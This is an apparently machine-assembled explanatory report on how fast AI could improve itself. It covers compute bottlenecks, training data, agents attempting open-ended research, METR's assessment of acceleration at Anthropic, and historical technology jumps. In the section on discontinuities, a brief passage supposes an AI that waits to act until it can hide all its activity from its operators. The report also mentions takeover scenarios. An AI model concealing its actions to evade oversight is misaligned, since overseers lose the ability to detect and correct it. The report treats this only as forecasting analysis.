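Estimates of σ from other parts of the economy are mostly low. One study of American manufacturing estimated it at 0.7, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports a range that would cap AI progress at between about 2 and 100 times its present speed. Tom Davidson, who wrote it, doubts that these figures carry over to AI research. The studies usually cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it many thousandfold. They also account for additional workers, but not smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as capable as a company's best employee rather than its median one.

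His main reply is that research needs experiments, but AI can reduce the computing power they take. It could design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and try out ideas on small models. Better algorithms also help, in a way that has no equivalent in a washing machine factory. If training a model of a given ability takes half as much computing power, the same computers can run twice as many experiments at that level.

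A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest models are informative, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. Davidson points out that the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. Progress in algorithms did not slow. This is a strong argument against a σ of zero but a weaker one against a moderate limit, because companies were also hiring researchers and running many more small experiments, which could have hidden the effect of having fewer large ones.

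Small experiments can mislead, however. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) discusses methods that help substantially only in large training runs. One of his examples is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a network for each piece of text. With the numbers he invents for illustration, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a very large one. A team that tested it only on small models could easily drop it.

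Davidson is more concerned that such methods inflate estimates of r. Some of the gain credited to better algorithms came from growing training runs, and that growth would stop in an explosion with fixed computing power. He thinks the error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their training runs have grown much. But in his own one-year illustration, the correction lowers the efficiency gain from about 3.3 times to 2.5 times. This would reduce r by about a quarter, which isn't small when several estimates put r close to 1.

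Davidson's best guess in the 2025 piece is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds the lower ceilings hard to believe after talking to AI researchers. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that efficiency could rise 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware, despite any shortage of computing power. He also says that where σ falls within his range makes little difference early on. By the formula, a thousand times as much labour would speed up research 10 times at 0.83 and 32 times at 1, a large difference, though even a 10-fold speed-up would fit ten years of research into one.

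### Training data for research skills

AI systems also have to learn to do research, and some parts of it are much easier to teach than others. In mathematics and programming, checking an answer is usually easier than finding it. A developer can have a model write and solve thousands of problems, keep the solutions that pass an automatic check and use them to train the next model. Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and receives a reward when one succeeds. This works best when a computer can check whether an approach succeeded.

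For other skills, developers need human experts. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds training environments for several AI companies. In *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, he describes environments that teach models to resist prompt injection, or hidden instructions meant to take control of a model. Building these environments takes people who are good at such attacks, and he says only a limited number are available to hire. He warns that developers who rush the work will "just produce slop".

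Some skills need trials in the real world. Much of what the staff of a chip factory know about running it has never been written down. Tom Reed, formerly a researcher at GovAI, an institute that studies AI governance, imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining each step. He thinks developers would need months of recordings before they could begin, the first attempt would fail, and learning to use this new kind of data would take longer still. He expects such delays to lengthen a takeoff by several years.

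Davidson, whom Transformer also interviewed, is more optimistic. He argues that much more efficient learning must be possible, because a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, with far less experience than Waymo's self-driving cars needed. He expects automated researchers to find a learning method that works across many fields and needs only a small amount of human data in each. Reed replies that they will probably be bad at exactly this kind of invention.

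A self-improvement loop could start without data about factories or law firms, so Reed's objection matters most if research itself depends on experience that automatic checks can't supply. He thinks it does, giving as examples designing experiments, research "taste" and coordinating dozens of projects.

Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, thinks machine-learning researchers can make most of the necessary data themselves. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, studied why pretraining improved between 2019 and 2026 and found that better data contributed more than better model designs. The data improved mainly because people found better ways to filter text and generate synthetic text, which takes no expertise outside machine learning. The study used public datasets and covered only pretraining, so it is weak evidence about the environments that McIntyre's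 company builds for later stages. Patel expects AI to build such environments too, and according to Noahpinion, he predicts that automated engineers will build tens of thousands of times more of them than exist now.

### Research judgement

In most tests of AI research, a system tries to improve a fixed score and doesn't have to choose what to investigate. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model trained to make predictions from tables is given data unlike any it has processed before. The agents could not look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers, and had spent months on the same questions, graded the results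 as they would a conference submission.

Each agent used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for running the model, further credit for experiments and full web access. The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other scored 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the authors had started with. They ran into trouble when early experiments gave disappointing results. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within its first 14 hours, mostly by testing them on artificial data, and then argued, with about 110 hours left, that no such detector could exist.

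Neither agent spent more than half of its $3,000. Both asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and most of the reviews were negative. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of trying a new approach. When the team repeated the second project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent ran out of money in just over two days and found a more realistic dataset, but it made many of the same mistakes.

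Two papers are very few. Before the experiment, the team asked twelve collaborators how likely an agent was to produce at least a borderline acceptable paper, and the median answer was 30 per cent. An agent with that success rate would fail twice in a row about half the time. But the papers were far from acceptable, and similar mistakes appeared in every run, which is better evidence than the count alone. (Most of the collaborators had also expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors, and they were wrong about that.)

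The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The paper acknowledges that some members of the core team, which includes Kapoor and Narayanan, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team also could not test Anthropic's strongest model, because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research. Kirgis and colleagues add that nobody outside the companies knows how much, if at all, their progress depends on open-ended research.

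The AI reviewers may matter more than the failed papers. They noticed many of the faults that human experts later criticised. If AI can reliably recognise poor research, developers could use its verdicts as rewards to train models to do better research, which would make judgement closer to a checkable skill. The study cannot show whether this would work, because the reviewers saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones as well.

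### Lambert's list of brakes

Nathan Lambert, who has helped build open language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks AI research is messy in ways that forecasts of an intelligence explosion leave out. He gave his reasons there in *State of play of AI progress* (2025) and extended them in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026).

- Benchmark scores rise quickly because companies train for the benchmarks, sometimes paying for new data that looks almost identical to the questions.
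- Much progress comes from poking around in data and following hunches. In one of Lambert's own projects, a small set of artificial examples about following instructions unexpectedly made a model better at mathematics.
- Reinforcement learning may spread to new areas slowly, as it has in robotics.
- AI is good at improving one number at a time, but a model with a better number is not always more useful, and the best researchers have to balance many goals at once.
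- Extra agents add less and less. A researcher can find work for three or four of them, but hardly anyone could think of 300 useful tasks a day.
- People decide who gets computing power, and no company will let AI systems spend billions of dollars' worth of it unsupervised.

Lambert expects large and disruptive improvements, but on a path closer to a straight line than an exponential. He suggests checking this by looking at how companies divide computing power between research and serving customers. If research strongly accelerated further research, companies would shift computing power towards it, so a falling share for research would support his view.

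Some items on his list are stronger than others. The first is a reason to distrust measurements of progress, but it would not slow progress itself. The last depends on decisions that managers could reverse under pressure from a competitor. The points about hunches and conflicting goals are more serious, and they fit what Kirgis and colleagues observed.

Lambert's 2025 post was a response to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. One commenter, who thinks an intelligence explosion is likely, replied that the scenario already allows for messy research. In it, AI that fully automates coding speeds up progress only fivefold (the commenter would guess threefold), and people without AI would need about five more years to get from there to AI that can do all of the research. By then, AI is better than people at the messy parts too. It supplies as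 much labour as 8 million researchers but speeds up progress only about 25-fold. Lambert and *AI 2027* therefore agree that extra labour brings steeply diminishing returns, but they disagree about how long AI will remain bad at the parts of research that have no clear score.

### The comparison with mathematics

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Earlier in 2026 he had thought that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He argues that AI research is similar enough to mathematics for AI to improve as rapidly at it. In 2024, models could barely solve any problems from a high-school mathematics competition. In 2025 they reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later OpenAI announced the Navier–Stokes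 result.

Toby Ord objects that he sees very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that these systems solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics without that ability, and that AI research needs it even less. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing topology was worth more to them than any number of minor proofs. AI companies mostly want methods that make models better, whether or not anyone understands why. Many such methods combine existing ideas. For example, researchers were already using attention, a way of passing information across long texts, when a 2017 paper used it to build the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Patel reports that the AI researcher Sholto Douglas argues someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier.

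Even in mathematics, people still make some of the research choices. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported in late November that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. It added that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies. If AI research goes the same way, human judgement could remain necessary but slow progress very little, because choosing a problem takes much less time than solving it.

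The comparison works only if AI research has good scores to aim for. One critic, Cindy Wu, objects that finding a measure that a system can't game is most of the work. Patel answers that several already exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. They could also test whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 can work out general relativity. The first measure is precise and easy to compute, but Lambert says this kind of score can improve without making a model more useful. Success on the last would be impressive evidence of scientific ability, but the test would be a poor guide for choosing the next experiment.

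Scores can also mislead researchers for a long time. The introduction to *Terence Tao*, a Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematician, notes that Copernicus's model of the solar system, which used circular orbits, was less accurate than Ptolemy's Earth-centred model. A researcher who cared only about accurate predictions would have kept Ptolemy's. The danger is smaller in AI research because most experiments give an answer within days or months, but a promising new design may still score worse at first than an old one refined over years.

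Checking a result also takes far more compute in AI research than in mathematics. A computer can verify a formal proof with little compute, but showing that a training method works for the largest models takes a large training run. Noahpinion quotes Patel's estimate that an automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. Suppose a company replaced each of its researchers with an automated one and bought no new computers. With equal weights on labour and compute, its research would go about twice as fast if σ is 0.5, 7 times as fast if σ is 1 and 16 times as fast if σ is 2.

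## What has been measured inside AI companies

Until late 2026, outsiders had to judge the speed of self-improvement from released models and the companies' own reports. On 5 November, METR published the first outside assessment of how much AI speeds up research at a leading AI company. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason.

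### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, on its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, who held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the data it saw, which includes test scores of unreleased models, figures for training compute and headcount, records of how efficient training had become, internal surveys and counts of the code employees wrote.

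METR's main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR found that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. An Associated Press report by Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

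After weighing its other evidence too, METR judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

METR's estimate depends partly on models that Anthropic has not released. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) says that Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Anthropic finished training three of these newer models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

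METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up as of October 2026, which would mean that AI alone has multiplied the pace by 1.8. The guess does not cover the whole preceding year, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI doing research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked which curve best predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of the four measures gave strong evidence of acceleration, caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new training method like the one behind these models can raise the pace for a while even if people invent it without AI's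 help.

METR also looked for the limits that the gradual view relies on. It saw no evidence that shortages of algorithmic ideas, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back progress in the next twelve months. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its current view, so the finding offers only limited support to people who expect an explosion.

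### Reasons for caution

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and disclose that they depended on the removed material. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defending the cuts. He said that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and might help others go faster, but he accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check.

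Readers can still see how METR got from the index to 1.9, but because of the cuts they have to take the 80 per cent and the finding about bottlenecks largely on trust. Even full access would not settle everything, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR's own team disagreed about some of it.

The index favours tasks that are easy to check, such as code that passes or fails its tests. METR accepts that the index may therefore exaggerate the real improvement. In the experiment by Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, AI agents handled the engineering without help but gave up too soon on open-ended questions. A company's models could improve twice as fast at engineering and hardly at all on open-ended questions, and the index would mostly reflect the engineering gains.

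The estimated speed-up depends as much on the earlier rate of progress as on the later one, and METR notes that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If a fairer baseline were 20 per cent higher, the speed-up would be about 1.6 times rather than 1.9. Different choices of analysis gave METR estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. As Bot Mutiny explains, METR sees two possible reasons for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would be a reason to leave the rivals out.

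Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them and seldom by making contributions of its own, though METR saw signs that autonomous work would soon matter more. METR therefore measured what Dean Ball calls weak recursion, in which people are still part of the loop, and its result is only indirect evidence about what would happen without them.

### Anthropic's own threshold

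Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that its research had passed a warning line set in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The line is passed if an Anthropic model could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. It is also passed if Anthropic observes or expects progress in AI capabilities at double both the rate it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. In the second case, automation must plausibly have caused a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

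Doubling the rate of progress is a more demanding standard than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple, for a ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still tripled, algorithmic efficiency would have to rise 27-fold, which is three years of ordinary algorithmic progress.

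Anthropic had been close to this line since the summer. Its public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of two. In *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Brinsa (2026) contrasts this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two and called a figure above two "plausible". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that the models of 15 July might already have crossed the line, and calculated that the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not yet crossed it.

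*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's sale of shares. On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, had probably not met the threshold. This is compatible with the announcement, which was about the direction of the whole company rather than a single model.

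It is sensible for Anthropic to rely on expectations, because a benchmark trend reflects research finished months ago, and a company that waits for the trend to become clear will act late. But outsiders cannot examine the forecasts. Anthropic has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects or when, and forecasts of future models' results were among the material it cut from METR's report. A company about to sell shares also has a legal reason to mention risks early and a commercial reason to sound ahead of its rivals. The announcement therefore adds little to METR's findings, which draw on much of the same data.

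### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers far more than twice as fast. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that speedup at about tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra starts from the fact that a model's capability comes partly from training compute and partly from better algorithms. METR found no acceleration in training compute, so better algorithms must supply all the extra progress. If each source normally supplies half, doubling the total while compute's contribution stays the same means the contribution from algorithms must rise from a half to one and a half, three times its old pace. If algorithms normally supply two-thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra's own range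 is 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are both uncertain.

Cotra's second step is to estimate how much labour faster algorithmic progress would take. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. Progress then grows as the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

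The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing to hold the new pace. Cotra puts the uplift after several months of this at roughly tenfold, but stresses that it could be much more or much less. She compares a tenfold uplift to researchers working in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This is worth more than giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, because a team of ten does less than ten times the work of one person.

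The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Points on Anthropic's index measure overall capability, including skills that are hard to test.
- The pace really has doubled, and AI caused most of the increase.
- Computing power for experiments has grown at its usual rate. METR's public finding covers only training.
- Labour and experiments matter equally, and neither strictly limits the other.
- Ideas get harder to find at about the rate they used to, and AI has been the main cause of the speed-up for only a few months.

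The result depends heavily on the size of the speed-up. The table applies Cotra's first two steps to several values from METR's report, assuming that algorithms normally supply half of all progress.

| Overall pace due to AI | Pace of algorithmic progress | Researcher uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 6.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
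| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is therefore consistent with an uplift between about 3 and 25. The figure of 1.8 comes from taking METR's 80 per cent guess literally.

The third step may deserve more weight than Cotra gives it. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that total research effort normally triples every year. On that assumption, a company that wants to double the pace of algorithmic progress needs twice its usual effort at first. But the stock of past research then grows faster too, and each further gain requires a proportional addition to that larger stock. After six months the company needs about 3.5 times its usual effort, and after a year six times. Under the square-root rule, the uplift must be 4 at first, 12 after six months and 36 after a year. Tripling the pace would require uplifts of 9, 81 and 729 at the same points.

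Nobody claims an uplift in the hundreds, so on these assumptions AI cannot have tripled the pace of algorithmic progress for a whole year. An uplift of ten is consistent with AI having made a smaller and more recent contribution, which fits METR's view that other causes accounted for much of the progress in late 2025. It is also possible that labour matters more than experiments, or that good ideas are running out more slowly than they used to.

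### Lines of code, surveys and trials

Other evidence on researcher uplift comes from the amount of code staff write. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates that if researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI helps them with nothing else, an eightfold rise in code multiplies their output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa is a METR researcher, but he gives his own opinion and says that others at METR disagree.

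This estimate of the gain in total output hardly depends on how well coding can substitute for thinking, writing and other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time coding and more on other work, so they could produce eight times as much code only if AI made them extremely fast at it. In one of Kwa's cases, they spend 17 per cent of their time coding, 23 times as fast as before, and their total output rises 2.75-fold. If coding is a good substitute, they spend nearly all their time on it, so they need a much smaller gain in speed to produce that much code. With 95 per cent of their time on coding and a 4.2-fold gain in speed, total output rises 3.1-fold.

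The eightfold figure is the weak point. AI may write longer code for the same purpose, and people ask it for charts and tools they wouldn't have bothered to build by hand. In METR's developer trial of early 2025, developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1 when he corrects for a factor of 1.8 and assumes that AI helps less with the most important code, though his central estimate is about 2.5.

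That is well below ten, but it applies to the spring, whereas Cotra's figure applies to the autumn. Kwa also guessed that an uplift of only about 3.5 would double research speed. His figure is lower mainly because he leaves out Cotra's first step and does not require faster algorithmic progress to make up for training compute that keeps growing at the same rate.

Estimates of researcher uplift rose steeply over the year, though they measure different things.

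| Source | Period | Basis | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| *My picture of the present in AI*, research engineering only | Early 2026 | Personal judgement | 1.4, then 1.6 |
| Anthropic's staff survey | March 2026 | Self-reports | 4 |
| Kwa | April to June 2026 | Code output | About 2.5 |
| Anthropic staff using Mythos 5 | Mid-2026 | Self-reports | About 6 |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model | October 2026 | Informal polls | About 12 |
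| Cotra | Autumn 2026 | Inference from METR's report | About 10 |

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12 that staff reported, but the match does not strongly confirm it. METR treated the informal polls as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and individual gains can differ from company-wide gains. In an earlier review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's survey for its sample size, coarse questions and framing.

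The developer trials show how wrong self-reports can be. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source programmers choose tasks, then randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The programmers believed AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.4. An error of that size would only reduce a reported twelvefold gain to about eightfold, but there is much more room for error in an estimate that large than in a small one.

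METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the first trial took 18 per cent less time to finish tasks with AI, while new recruits took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants said they held back tasks for the same reason, so the trial lost many of the people and tasks that would have gained most. METR therefore thinks the true gain was probably larger, and has been redesigning the study.

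These trials are reliable evidence that early tools helped less than their users thought. They provide little evidence about Anthropic in late 2026, where staff use much stronger models and do different work. The change among the ten repeat participants fits the rising estimates in the table, but ten people is a very small sample.

Counting discoveries would avoid some of the problems with measuring hours and lines of code. Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush did this for METR in August 2026, searching public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for an acceleration due to language models. Outsiders can inspect these results, but the records omit whatever companies keep secret, which probably includes the training methods that matter most to a self-improvement loop. A simple count also gives small and large findings the same weight.

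Ramez Naam, however, reads the results of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat, which would be surprising if research ability were improving twice as fast everywhere. He and METR could both be right, since they looked at different companies and METR's index covers only well-specified tasks. If the tasks explain the different findings, Naam's reading supports the view that AI is improving more slowly at the parts of research that are hard to score. It would help if OpenAI let an outside group examine its records, as Anthropic did.

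### What a doubled pace implies

METR's assessment is strong evidence against the claim that AI adds almost nothing to AI research. Even if the pace is only 1.3 times what it was and AI caused 80 per cent of the rise, Anthropic gains nearly three extra months of progress a year from AI. Anyone who still thinks the feedback is negligible has to argue that the index is badly misleading or that METR is wrong about the cause. The redactions leave room for either argument. But thezvi reports that the result surprised METR's own team and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. People who expected little acceleration are less likely to have read it into ambiguous data.

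The finding also bears on how tightly computing power limits research. If labour and computing power have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, adding labour alone can at most double research speed. By Cotra's first step, doubling the pace of overall progress requires algorithms to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast. If AI labour did most of that without a faster supply of computers for experiments, the limit must be higher than a doubling. At the bottom of METR's range, algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 times as fast, which is within that limit.

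A doubled pace is still gradual. Over twelve months and several models, Anthropic made about a year more progress than it would have at the old rate, which is far too little and too spread out to count as a discontinuity.

The assessment cannot yet show whether the acceleration compounds. METR's 1.9 is an average over a year. An average of about two could come from a pace that doubled and stayed there, one that was still rising in October 2026, or one that had already peaked. The table gives three such paths, measured in years of progress at the old rate.

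| Pace after October 2025 | Progress by April 2026 | By October 2026 | By October 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles at once and stays there | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Rises steadily from 1 to 3 in a year, then to 5 in the next | 0.75 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Jumps to 3, falls to 1 within a year and stays there | 1.25 | 2.0 | 3.0 |

All three give the same total for the first year. Halfway through that year, the first two differ by only three months of progress at the old rate, which is hard to detect with a handful of models and a confidence interval as wide as METR's. The estimate rose from 1.7 to 1.9 once METR added the newest models, which is a slight hint of a rising pace, but both figures lie well inside that interval.

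The most dramatic forecasts assume something like the second path or a steeper one. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom thezvi quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's data on how much of the company's research Claude leads to nearly full automation by the end of 2027. METR is more cautious. It sees a significant risk that further progress will bring faster acceleration, because it found neither clear bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns, but it warns that it may have missed important bottlenecks.

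By October 2027, the gap between the first two paths would equal two years of progress at the old rate, and an assessment like METR's should easily tell them apart. An assessment in April might not, since the gap would then be about nine months. If the second path is correct, clear evidence of it will come only after Anthropic's models have made several more years' worth of progress at the old rate.

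## Whether progress comes in jumps

An acceleration like the one METR measured at Anthropic leaves at least some time to notice it and respond, but a jump would leave much less. If many years' worth of progress can arrive at once, a reassuring trend this month is weak evidence about the next, and whoever makes the jump is suddenly far ahead.

### Slightly worse systems first

Christiano's *Takeoff speeds* contains the best-known argument against jumps, which is that before anyone builds an AI system that can transform the world, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has an enormous effect. He thinks this holds for most technologies, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. He also argues that investors would have reason to fund the weaker system first. If a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost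 certainly worth someone's while to raise half as much, train an AI that could merely transform the world, and collect six months of huge profits.

He also proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3 per cent growth a year, output takes 23 years to double, whereas doubling in four years requires 19 per cent a year. Bostrom, according to AI Impacts, reserves "slow" for takeoffs that last decades or centuries. Astral Codex Ten reports that Christiano gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

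Christiano's test measures output, which depends on adoption as well as ability. Yudkowsky expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep weaker systems from changing the economy much, so that output grows by about 5 per cent a year until a superintelligence abruptly kills everyone. In that case the world would fail the test even if AI's abilities had risen smoothly, so finding out whether they jump requires measuring them directly.

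### When one part is missing

In an online discussion of Christiano's essay (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky accepts that a slightly worse system nearly always comes first, but denies that it must be only slightly less useful. A design with 19 of the 20 insights it needs may do far less than 95 per cent of the job. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was almost critical but produced hardly any power. The Wright brothers built prototypes, but not ones that flew 80 per cent slower. AlphaGo added little to existing AI techniques but still broke the trend in computer go.

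Some thresholds depend on an AI's situation rather than on the AI itself. An AI that can hide 95 per cent of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to wait, because they would still catch it. Once it can hide everything, it no longer has that reason, so a small gain in skill could produce a large change in behaviour.

Christiano argues that AI will be mediocre at self-improvement before it is great at it. Yudkowsky objects that feedback loops do not work so smoothly, and compares a reactor in which each neutron produces 0.999 new ones with a reactor in which it produces 1.001. After 10,000 generations, the neutrons in the first have almost died out, while those in the second have multiplied about 22,000-fold. But the contrast looks sudden only because a generation of neutrons lasts a fraction of a second. If a round of AI development takes three months, 10,000 rounds take 2,500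 years. A loop that slow could take off abruptly only if its strength jumped from well below the threshold for growth to well above it, or if the rounds became far shorter.

Progress might jump if an AI could edit its own workings. *Examining intuitions around discontinuity driven by recursive self improvement (RSI)* gives a good reason to doubt this, because the AI would still have to find out which of a vast number of possible edits help, a problem every training method already faces. The post does not cover research by automated researchers, which is the more serious possible source of a jump.

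In AI research, people can also do the parts that AI cannot. An AI that writes good code but chooses experiments badly is still valuable to someone who can choose them, whereas an aeroplane without wings is useless. This supports Christiano's view that progress will be gradual, though much of the speed-up could still come when the last tasks are automated. Suppose a project takes 100 hours of human work, and AI does its share in almost no time. Automating 50 of the hours makes the project twice as fast, automating 90 makes it ten times as fast, and automating 99 makes it a hundred times as fast. A shortage of computing power for experiments would reduce those final gains, but how much depends on the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labour, which nobody has firmly established.

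### Jumps in the history of technology

In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), AI Impacts tried to establish how often technologies jump. The researchers collected suggestions of inventions that might have caused a jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one they chose a measure, such as the cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered historical data. They then extended the earlier trend, usually as a straight line or an exponential, and calculated how many years ahead of that trend each new result arrived.

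Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has gained 200 units in five years, which would have taken 100 years at the old rate. AI Impacts would count that as a discontinuity of 95 years. The group counted jumps of at least ten years, called those of at least a hundred "large", and called a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new result to stand out.

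Across 38 trends, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) found 88 jumps of ten or more years' progress, 39 of them large. Many came from sparse or noisy data, and only ten events caused a jump that was both large and robust. The paper describes these events and suggests reasons for most of them.

| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
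| *Great Eastern* steamship | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | The first cable had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 | Demand for a weapon of terror |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 | Aircraft gained enough range |
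| George Washington Bridge | Length of span | Over 100 | New theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for weight | About 7,000 | New physics, a threshold, huge spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 | Long range requires great speed |
| YBCO superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | New class of materials |

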